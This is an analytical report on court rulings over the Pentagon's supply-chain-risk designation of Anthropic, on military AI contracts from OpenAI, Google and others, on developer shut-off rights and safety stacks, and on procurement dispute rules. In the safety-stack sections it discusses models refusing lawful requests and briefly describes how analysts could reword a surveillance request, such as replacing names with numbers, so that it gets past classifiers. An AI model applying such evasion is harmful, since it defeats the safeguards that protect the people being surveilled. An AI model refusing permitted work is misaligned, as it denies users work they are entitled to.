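The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing before Hegseth acted. The D.C. Circuit held that the need for speed allowed him to act without one. It also found that any breach of the statute's notice rules had done no harm, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. This chance to respond was a limited remedy, since Anthropic was asking an official to reverse a decision he had already announced in public. The claim of urgency was also hard to reconcile with the phase-out. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude during that period while forbidding other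 contractors to use the model, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. Because the word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she wrote, it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

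Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the specific words before it. If a park bans visitors from "burning, poisoning or otherwise treating" its trees, a visitor who waters them has not broken the rule. The majority's reading also makes the word "maliciously" almost redundant. Anyone who adds an unwanted function to a product has manipulated its design, so Congress had no reason to mention malice if motives never matter.

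The text also gives the majority some support. Congress had the 2011 law as a model when it wrote the 2018 law, but it replaced "adversary" with "any person" and added "extract data", which a company can do for ordinary commercial reasons. These changes show that Congress wanted the 2018 law to cover more people and more kinds of conduct, but not that it wanted to cover a supplier who states its restrictions openly. An American company can be a saboteur without being a foreign adversary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, takes a view close to Henderson's, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

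Henderson's reading fits the purpose of a security law better. An agency that knows of a restriction before it buys can plan for it, for instance by using another model for autonomous weapons. It needs special powers against suppliers who might plant a hidden flaw because it cannot plan for one. The weakness in this argument is that a published restriction may not make clear what it covers. If the Pentagon and Anthropic read the same clause differently during an operation, the restriction can still surprise the people relying on it.

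### Whether control over updates amounts to a switch

The majority had to show that Anthropic, because it trains the next Claude, might deny the Pentagon its use. This required showing that Anthropic can build new refusals into a later version and that the Pentagon cannot avoid adopting that version, and both claims are partly true.

Anthropic can train new refusals into a model, deliberately or as a side effect. Katsas described how the company trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document of principles that its chief scientist said included "respecting values such as individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained this way might well refuse a surveillance task, even if the usage policy itself has no technical effect on the model. This argument is stronger than any Michael made in March, because models do refuse requests. However, the refusals at the disease-control agency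 came from the commercial version of Claude, not the military version.

But the Pentagon decides when to install an update and can keep the old version while it looks for another supplier. The majority still wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as Defense News reported. For an update to cause that, the developer would have to introduce a harmful refusal and the Pentagon's testers would have to miss it. This could happen, but it would give the developer much less direct power than a switch, because the developer cannot choose when the model fails.

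The argument, if it works, also applies very widely. Every developer of a large language model trains new models to replace its current ones, and every military customer wants a recent one. A company might accept any lawful use and have no dispute with the Pentagon, but train its model to refuse questions about making nerve agents. If an army unit that works on chemical defence then asks a lawful question and gets a refusal, the company is, on the majority's reading, a person who has manipulated the design of a product so as to deny one of its uses, however good its reasons. A maker of mapping software that removes a feature in its next release could fit the same definition.

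So the definition, as the majority read it, would cover nearly every AI supplier and many other software companies. Rao's remark about a black box could also apply to other suppliers, since the government had conceded to Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque model. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, both likely replacements, seem to have shared this worry, and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of computer and communications companies, whose association had also backed Anthropic in the case.

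### The case for the majority

A defender of the ruling can accept that the definition is broad and argue that its use is limited in other ways. A supplier that fits the definition can be excluded only if an agency head finds in writing that the exclusion is necessary, and the D.C. Circuit can review that finding. No defence secretary would want to exclude every AI supplier, because the Pentagon would have no models left. On this argument, the statute creates a wide power that officials are meant to use only against suppliers who cause a particular problem.

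The government's objection to Anthropic was that it insisted on keeping control over lawful uses. Joel Thayer makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer, who also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that follows when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Many developers can train refusals into a model, but one that also claims the right to decide which lawful missions are acceptable has told its customer that it may use that ability. A commander has reason to treat this supplier differently from one that promises to help with any lawful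 task and fixes refusals when they occur.

This is the best answer to the charge that the ruling covers everyone, and a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else. Democratic governments should decide how their armed forces fight, and soldiers shouldn't have to guess which clause a supplier might invoke. It also explains why ending Anthropic's own contract might not have been enough, since the Pentagon could still have received Claude inside contractors' products.

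The argument is weaker as a reason for a formal finding of security risk. The Pentagon could have specified in its contracts which models contractors must keep out of which systems. That would have taken more work than a designation, but it would have let officials exclude Claude from weapons and still allow it for writing reports. Relying on these officials to use a broad power sensibly is also uncomfortable, since a federal judge had just found that they used a related power to retaliate against a critic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. That is an advocate's phrase, and the requirement of a written finding is still a check, though it may be a fairly weak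 one after the ruling on a clean break.

### What the rulings mean for a shut-off clause

Both cases concerned restrictions on use and the refusal to drop them, so neither court had to decide whether a developer may keep a shut-off right. Still, their reasoning gives a fair idea of how each would treat a clause letting a developer suspend a government customer for, say, mass surveillance of citizens.

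Under Lin's ruling, the clause would not make the developer a supply chain risk, because the government could read it before signing and openly reserving a right isn't sabotage. The Pentagon could refuse the clause, choose a competitor, or end the relationship if the developer insisted. It could not use the 2011 law to punish the company for asking for the clause or publicly explaining why. But a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this one doesn't protect the developer against the 2018 law.

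The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the same clause dangerous for the developer. If the developer hosts the model, suspending the customer would deny the product's function far more directly than a trained refusal does. The agency could exclude the developer for what it might do, and the developer's good reasons would not matter. Because no other court may hear these challenges, the ruling governs designations under the 2018 law nationwide, including any by civilian agencies. A welfare department could in principle use the law as the Pentagon did, though it would have more difficulty showing that national security was at stake.

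It isn't clear how far the majority's reasoning extends. Nearly all commercial contracts let a supplier stop work if the customer doesn't pay, and the judges surely did not mean to call every such supplier a security risk. A clause tied to non-payment or to a court's finding of illegality would probably be safer than one tied to the developer's own list of forbidden uses. The reasoning is most problematic for a developer that claims the right to decide which lawful uses to allow.

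Giving up the technical means to switch off a model gives a developer limited protection. Anthropic had no way to stop the copies of Claude on military systems, but it still lost because it would train the next version. A developer that accepts any lawful use also still falls within the definition, because it will go on training refusals into its models. Accepting those uses helps mainly by removing the government's reason to use the law. After this ruling, a developer's safety depends a good deal on staying on good terms with the agency that buys from it.

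The ruling may also affect how developers argue for their terms. The D.C. Circuit protected Anthropic's right to campaign for AI regulation but not its refusal to sign, and a company that publicly explains a refusal is doing both. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If they do, the public will learn less about which uses a developer objected to and whether it accepted them anyway.

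### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (*en banc*). It argues that the majority's decision conflicts with Lin's decision and with earlier rulings of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress had required.

The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the importance of the question and the divided panel also make a rehearing more likely than usual. Until the court acts, the designation stays in force, and contractors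 may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic could also ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Any appeal from Lin's ruling would go first to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco. That court would interpret the 2011 law, so even a full victory for Anthropic there would leave the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law in place. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED reported after the September decision that both cases could face years of appeals. Developers that negotiate with the government in the meantime have to write their contracts under both rulings.

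## The shut-off terms that OpenAI, Google and other developers accepted

While Anthropic fought its designation, several competitors signed agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI has published parts of its contract, journalists have quoted parts of Google's, and a lawsuit has produced redacted records from four companies. OpenAI and Google both agreed to allow any lawful use, but they differed on who controls the safeguards around the model.

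### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI reached its agreement on Friday 27 February 2026, hours after Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. The talks had begun only that Wednesday, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the blogger thezvi (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that this was too fast.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the agreement's main clauses. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, or make other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person. The Pentagon also agreed not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

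These limits mostly repeat rules that the Pentagon already has to follow. If the Pentagon dropped a policy requiring human control of some weapon, the weapons clause would, on a plain reading, no longer cover that weapon. OpenAI disagrees, and says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change. The text gives this some support, because it cites the directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but it doesn't specify which version of the surveillance laws applies. One critic told Fortune (2026) that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the Pentagon from changing its policies, and almost all the legal opinions that thezvi gathered rejected OpenAI's reading.

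After a public backlash, OpenAI announced stronger wording on 2 March. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon understands this to forbid deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. Its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. A day later, OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed the new language, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

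The sentence about bought data is stricter than current law, which lets intelligence agencies analyse commercial databases about Americans. It also resembles what Anthropic had wanted. According to thezvi, the Pentagon's last talks with Anthropic failed because officials insisted on analysing large amounts of such data. Charlie Bullock, whom thezvi quotes, was puzzled that the Pentagon would give OpenAI something so close to what it had just punished Anthropic for requesting.

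Another of them, the former Pentagon official Brad Carson, thought the new wording was an improvement but showed how a determined government lawyer could get around it. US intelligence law defines "surveillance" roughly as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that searching purchased records is not surveillance. "Tracking" implies following someone over time, so a single search for people who visited a mosque in Tulsa might not count as tracking.

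### What OpenAI could do about a breach

OpenAI also said in its statement that it "could terminate" the contract "if the counterparty violates the terms", but that it did not expect this to happen. The contract language it published contains no termination clause. The public does not know how much notice OpenAI must give, whether the Pentagon would have time to fix a breach, or whether service would continue during a wind-down period. OpenAI also has not said whether it may suspend the service during a dispute over a breach.

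Because the contract permits so much, few government actions would breach it and let OpenAI end it. OpenAI could leave over forbidden surveillance, but it could not call a lawful military operation a breach just because its staff objected. Altman told employees on 3 March that the company does not "get to make operational decisions", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. He said they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but they "don't get to weigh in on that."

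Anthropic had wanted the contract to forbid two uses even if they were legal. With such a clause, a developer only has to show that the use took place. Under most of OpenAI's terms, the developer would also have to show that the use was illegal or broke a Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon's lawyers would probably disagree.

Altman also said that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Pentagon considered them legal. As thezvi points out, this is hard to reconcile with Altman's view that interpreting the law is not OpenAI's job. In practice, OpenAI would probably apply its own interpretation of the law through the software around the model.

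### Whether a safety stack is a shut-off ability

OpenAI agreed to deploy its models only through the cloud, with a safety stack that it runs and updates. It says it keeps "full discretion" over this stack, will not supply models without safety training, and will not put its models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as drones). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will work alongside the government. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Altman told staff the government would not force OpenAI to make a model comply if it refused a task. OpenAI would also choose which models to deploy and where.

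Suppose a military office asks OpenAI's model to search Americans' phone-location records and name everyone who visited certain addresses. A classifier, a small model that monitors the main one, could block the request before the main model answers. If the classifier missed it, the main model might decline because of its training, or another classifier might hold back the answer. If analysts then found a wording that got through, OpenAI could update its classifiers without training a new model.

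OpenAI's power to add blocking rules is very close to a shut-off ability, because a company that can block one kind of request can presumably block all of them. Anthropic had no such control over Claude on military systems. Ramasamy told Judge Lin under oath that Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything. Earlier, in March, thezvi had written that Claude Gov, too, had classifiers that could refuse requests outright, but the sworn evidence is more reliable. So OpenAI probably kept more power to stop its model than Anthropic had when the Pentagon accused Anthropic of planning to stop Claude.

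OpenAI's control still depends on access to a classified system. Its staff need clearances, which the government can revoke, and the company has not said whether the stack would keep running without cleared staff. The Pentagon might also be able to bypass the stack if it or a cloud company operates the servers.

OpenAI might also lack the right to block the Pentagon's requests. Blocking all of the Pentagon's work would conflict with a promise to allow all lawful purposes, and blocking some of it might too. According to thezvi, both sides cared so much about that phrase because they believed it would make it illegal to build a stack that deliberately refuses lawful, safe requests, though thezvi did not endorse this view. The clauses OpenAI published do not mention the stack, so outsiders cannot check whether "full discretion" is a contractual right or OpenAI's description of how it expects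 the relationship to work.

Blocking a request is much safer for everyone else who depends on the model than closing an account. The office with the location records would lose one answer, while a military hospital could keep using the same model to summarise patient notes. OpenAI also would not have to win a legal argument before acting. But a filter can block legitimate work by mistake, and an officer who needs an answer within a minute may not have time to ask for a correction.

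The Pentagon may have preferred a filter because a filter follows rules set in advance, so a commander does not have to discuss an operation with a company executive. Before the deal, defence officials said they worried that Anthropic might question how they used its technology at critical moments, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Yet the government later told Judge Lin that undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products, reflecting the company's private morality, could endanger soldiers and civilians, according to Lawfare. Filters that OpenAI can change at its own discretion carry at least as much of this risk. They also fit poorly with NSPM-11, the White House memorandum against this kind of supplier control.

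### Anthropic's criticism and OpenAI's defence

Amodei thought the stack would do little against military misuse. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, he called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", as quoted by The Decoder. The figures are a guess, and Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologised. But he gave a serious technical reason, which is that a model has no information about whether a human is supervising what happens with its output. A request to rank vehicles by how likely they are to carry missiles looks the same whether an officer will study the list or a program will pass it straight to a weapon.

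Surveillance raises the same problem. The location request is suspicious because it asks for names, but an analyst could replace the names with numbers and match them up later on another computer. The request reaching the stack would then look like ordinary data sorting.

OpenAI had already defended its approach on 28 February, in reply to Anthropic's public objections. It argued that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies, whereas its own safeguards worked in layers. It also said that a cloud service could not power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would require a model on the device itself.

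This argument is weak. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* points out that cloud networks can also run automated decision-making systems, though they are easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. A model in the cloud could choose a target and send it to a drone as long as the connection held. According to thezvi, Anthropic believed that a model used this way would run in the cloud anyway, so the restriction made no difference.

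OpenAI's cleared staff are a better answer to Amodei, because an engineer who knows what a project is for can recognise a harmful use that a filter would miss. How much this helps depends on how many projects the staff can see and whether they have the authority to stop one. OpenAI hasn't explained either.

Competition also limits how strict OpenAI's safety stack can be, because officials can send the work to another company's model if OpenAI blocks too much. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's technical lead would keep the government interested even if the "safety stack annoys them", according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems*. He expected at least one competitor, probably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

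### Google's agreement

Google reached its own classified agreement with the Pentagon in late April 2026. The Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The Information first reported the terms, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes them. Under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use the system to run autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans on a mass scale without "appropriate human oversight and control". The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

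Google's restriction is looser than OpenAI's. It uses "should not", which a court could read as only a shared expectation. Contracts normally use "shall not" for a prohibition, as OpenAI's does. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The sentence might even permit mass surveillance with appropriate oversight.

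Anthropic's lawyers had objected to similar wording in their own negotiations. The Pentagon offered to keep the ability to "override or disable the AI system" itself, but only "as appropriate", and the lawyers thought these words would let it avoid the commitment. Because the clause gave the off switch to the Pentagon, it could protect soldiers if a model malfunctioned, but it would not protect citizens if the Pentagon misused a working model.

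The veto clause's effect on Google's shut-off right depends on how broadly the clause is read. Under a narrow reading, Google has no say in particular operations but could still end the contract under whatever termination terms it has. Under a broad reading, Google also could not suspend service in protest at a lawful operation, since this would block the operation just as a veto would. The Pentagon would probably argue for the broad reading, given that it described Anthropic's contract terms as an "operational veto". The clause does not cover unlawful decisions, but the reported text does not specify who determines what is lawful.

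Google also gave up more control over its safeguards than OpenAI did. According to Tom's Hardware, Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The filters could still catch an analyst who misuses Gemini against the department's wishes, but they would offer little protection if the department itself wanted the misuse, because it could ask Google to loosen them. OpenAI could in principle refuse such a request.

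Google can still decline projects before anyone depends on its software. Tom's Hardware also reported that the company had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm programme. Declining work this early does not leave a unit without its software mid-operation, but it gives Google no control over what the Pentagon does with Gemini under the contract the company signed.

### xAI and the other suppliers

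xAI agreed to classified use at about the same time as OpenAI, but neither it nor the Pentagon has published the terms. Altman's prediction that xAI would do whatever officials wanted is a competitor's guess, made before a trial in which he and Musk were opponents, and it is not evidence of what xAI signed.

By May, the Pentagon had agreements for its classified networks with seven companies: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI (PrivacySavvy, *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's, which probably means they agreed to allow any lawful use. We can infer little from this about their safeguards, because OpenAI and Google both agreed to allow any lawful use and still disagreed about who should control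 the filters.

Having several suppliers makes a shut-off less dangerous for the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware reported that Cameron Stanley, who heads the department's AI work, wants to avoid relying on any one company. If OpenAI ended its contract, officers might move to Gemini on the same network. In June, Michael said that OpenAI's and Google's models were replacing Anthropic's on classified networks with minimal disruption, according to MeriTalk. The months of work needed to remove Claude suggest that he was too optimistic. A second model helps in an emergency only if the Pentagon has already tested it with the software people use.

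### The contract records released in September

The Intercept, a US news site, obtained the records published in September 2026 through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They cover agreements worth up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, along with later amendments to those agreements. Only one document, OpenAI's, concerns a classified deployment. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents.

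All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision for a two-way exchange between the company and the Pentagon. This could help a developer learn how the military uses its model, but it may not give the developer access to the prompts and answers that would reveal misuse. The most important shut-off terms are unknown because of redactions and missing papers. No termination, suspension or continuity clause is public, so outsiders cannot tell how long any of the companies would have to keep supplying the Pentagon after a dispute.

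Standard government terms may not fill this gap. The contract database HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as an "other transaction agreement", a type of deal that falls outside most federal purchasing rules, so the two sides can largely negotiate their own terms for ending it. The database gives an end date of 15 June 2027, after a one-year extension. If OpenAI and the Pentagon do not extend the award again, the company could then stop supplying under it without accusing anyone of a breach.

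The most disputed document is an amendment labelled P00003, which calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the amendment that day. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told Biddle that the company had never agreed to the phrase. He said the released document appeared to be an earlier draft, and the Pentagon had removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it.

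Some evidence counts against this explanation. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract.

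A government office could easily release the wrong version of a long document, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the signed amendment could disprove it. Until the Pentagon releases that amendment, it is unclear whether OpenAI accepted the phrase on 6 February. Even if it did, the agreement OpenAI announced three weeks later may have replaced the phrase.

The phrase would matter a lot if it were binding. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, rightly or mistakenly. OpenAI could lower it by teaching the model to recognise legitimate military questions, which would help officers without weakening any restriction. But a duty to keep refusals to a minimum would also give the Pentagon grounds to complain whenever the stack blocked something, which would greatly weaken OpenAI's "full discretion". The document at least shows that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals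 shortly before OpenAI announced that it controlled them.

The table sets out what each company is known to have accepted.

| Developer | Permitted uses | Right to terminate | Right to suspend | Control of safeguards | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with limits on autonomous weapons, high-stakes decisions and domestic surveillance | Yes, for a breach, according to OpenAI | Not public | OpenAI, which says it has full discretion | Notice and wind-down terms; whether the stack may refuse lawful requests; the final text of P00003 |
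| Google | Any lawful government purpose; mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "should not" occur without appropriate oversight | Not public | Not public; no veto over lawful operations | Google must help adjust them when the government asks | Whether suspending service would count as a veto; who decides what is lawful |
| xAI | Reportedly any lawful use | Not public | Not public | Not public | The whole text |
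| Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia | Reportedly similar to Google's | Not public | Not public | Not public | Whether the similarity extends beyond permitted uses |
| Reflection | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | The whole text |

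## Leaving violations to the government's own legal processes

The public records of the Pentagon's AI agreements do not show what happens in a dispute. Under federal purchasing law, the supplier in an ordinary contract normally keeps working, files a claim, and waits for someone else to decide who was right. Officials who oppose shut-off rights want AI developers to do the same. Whether that would protect the public depends on who else would discover a violation and whether they could stop it in time.

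### The duty to keep working

The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 governs disagreements between federal agencies and their contractors. Agencies apply it through a standard clause, *52.233-1 Disputes* (2014), in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Paragraph (i) says the contractor "shall proceed diligently with performance" until the claim is finally resolved. Until then, the contractor must also comply with any decision of the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency, even while contesting that decision.

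The basic clause has a gap because paragraph (i) covers only claims "arising under" the contract. *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewritten rulebook, defines these as claims that another clause of the contract could resolve. A dispute over a price adjustment would usually qualify, since contracts have clauses on adjusting prices. A complaint that an agency broke the usage policy probably would not, unless the contract provided a remedy for it. Without one, the complaint would only "relate to" the contract, and the basic clause would not clearly oblige the developer to keep performing the contract.

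A stricter version of the clause, Alternate I, covers both kinds of claim. DFARS's *233.215 Contract clauses* (2026), part of the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, requires Alternate I for ships, aircraft and missiles, and whenever the contracting officer decides that continued performance is vital to national security or public health. An officer buying a model for intelligence work could easily decide that it is.

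Software companies normally attach their standard terms to a sale, but the General Services Administration (GSA) overrides parts of those terms in its own contracts for commercial software. Under paragraph (w)(1)(iv) of GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), the supplier may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend any rights granted to the Government" unless the contract allows it. A supplier that believes an agency is in breach must pursue a claim and keep performing in the meantime. A rulemaking notice on govinfo, the government's publications site, explains that a supplier's termination clause may let it end a contract merely because it alleges a breach, whereas the Contract Disputes Act requires a process for resolving the allegation.

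If an agency bought Claude on these terms, Anthropic could not rely on its usual right to suspend a customer it reasonably suspects of a violation. It would also lose the arbitration and most of the court orders that its commercial terms provide for. Anthropic could still audit the agency at its own expense, but the clause's main remedy for a violation is to bill the agency. That works when an agency has more users than it paid for, but it would not remedy the harm if the agency used Claude to compile a surveillance list.

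The exception for what "this contract" allows would probably protect a suspension right that the agency had agreed to in the contract itself, but it would not protect one in the developer's standard terms. It is also unclear whether a filter that blocks a forbidden request "suspends" anything, because the agency may never have had a right to make that request.

These rules have two sets of section numbers because the government is rewriting the FAR. In the new text, section 33.205-7 explains the duty to continue and section 33.205-9 explains when officers should use Alternate I, while the disputes clause keeps its old number. Agencies have been using the new text under temporary deviations, and Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* describes the proposal to make it permanent. GSA's clause dates from January 2023 and still appeared in the June 2026 edition of its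 acquisition manual.

### What a claim would achieve

Suppose the agency that used Claude to search phone-location records had bought it through GSA, with Anthropic's usage policy in the contract. If Anthropic found out, it could send the contracting officer a claim asking for a ruling that the policy forbids the search. The disputes clause allows claims about the meaning of a contract as well as claims for money.

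The contracting officer works for the government Anthropic is accusing, and often for the agency accused of the violation. On a money claim above $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide or to name a later date. Otherwise, the officer is supposed to decide within a reasonable time. A missed deadline legally counts as a refusal. Anthropic could take a refusal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days, or to the Court of Federal Claims within a year.

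The analysts would probably have finished their list before the officer replied. Nothing in the process makes the agency pause, and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer, expects a ruling to come months or years after the contested use. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she explains that this kind of enforcement is reactive and usually ends in a payment. But Anthropic would have lost little money through the search, and the people on the list are not parties to the contract. The main benefit would be a ruling on what the policy means, which could deter the agency from running such a search again.

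The government is not bound in the same way. It can end most contracts for its own convenience, without alleging a breach, and can order changes to the work. In the Anthropic dispute, it went outside the contract process. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations argued to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a finding of security risk, and that the purchasing framework "protects no one" if an agency can do this. Officials need to use the disputes process themselves if they want suppliers to trust it.

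### Agreements outside the usual rules

These duties apply only to some purchases. *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Tillipman, Washington Technology, 2026) describes the main ways agencies buy AI. An agency buying commercial software normally starts from the supplier's own terms, including its usage policy. An agency that orders through GSA's schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, gets the terms GSA agreed to and generally cannot change them. If an agency adds an AI feature to an existing software agreement, that agreement usually governs the feature.

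Most of this does not apply to "other transactions", which Congress created for research, prototypes and some production. The Pentagon used them for its 2025 awards to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that they are binding contracts, but neither the FAR nor the Contract Disputes Act applies to them. The Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC, 2025) lists the Tucker Act among the laws that still apply. That law lets a supplier sue the United States for money in the Court of Federal Claims.

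Under an other transaction, the supplier therefore must keep working during a dispute only if the agreement requires it. A developer could negotiate the right to suspend service immediately, and the Pentagon could negotiate a promise never to do so. If the agreement doesn't address the question, a court might apply the ordinary rule that a serious breach by one side excuses the other from performing. A developer could then have more freedom to stop serving a military prototype than a welfare office that bought the same model through GSA, which is a strange result if the rules are meant to protect the most critical work.

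The developer may also have no contract with the government. Claude reached military users partly through Palantir's software. Tillipman points out that in such cases a private agreement between the two companies may set the developer's rights, and the developer might have no contract claim against the Pentagon.

### The administration's clause for AI contracts

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause proposed in March of that year, would have gone well beyond a duty to keep working. It would have granted an irrevocable licence, lasting as long as the contract, for any lawful purpose. It also barred refusals based on the supplier's discretionary policies, but did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. Anthropic would therefore have had to remove a filter that blocked the location search, but could have left in place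 a refusal trained into Claude, even though the two would look the same to the analyst.

The draft would also have made misuse harder for the supplier to notice. Under its "eyes off" rule, the supplier's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the government would see a log of each occasion. The rule protects confidential records from curious employees, but it would probably also have stopped Anthropic's reviewers from reading prompts just to check them against the usage policy. The draft let the government suspend use for poor performance but gave the supplier no right to suspend it.

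Some of the draft was more flexible, allowing an agency and a supplier to agree to revise the licence for a particular order. The draft also required suppliers to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. This would have protected people who depended on the service without giving the agency any new power over them.

Industry immediately criticised the draft's breadth, its ban on foreign components and the unlimited licence, according to Jenner & Block. Tillipman called the draft "governance by sledgehammer". GSA's June revision limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This lets a developer object to uses outside the contract without relying on its own usage policy. For example, if an agency had bought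 Claude to draft benefit letters, using it to name the visitors to certain addresses would fall outside the contract's scope.

The June text still left it unclear whether developers could monitor for misuse. Suppliers could use government data, including many logs, only to perform the contract, provide support, or do what the contracting officer approved in writing. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, Tillipman (2026) criticised the draft for not defining which operational records the restriction covered. A developer could not be sure that searching its logs for misuse counted as "performing" the contract.

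Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had objections to GSA's revised AI clause in August, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause at the start of October as a deviation, a change to its buying rules that comes before formal rulemaking. The clause incorporated some of the public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*) and took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). GSA can now use the clause in new contracts, and the formal rulemaking has yet to follow.

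### Who would catch the location search

The developer can bring a contract claim only if it knows about the violation. If the agency bought the location records from a data broker, as several agencies have done, and kept the project secret, the developer might not know. The public would then have to rely on the government's other checks.

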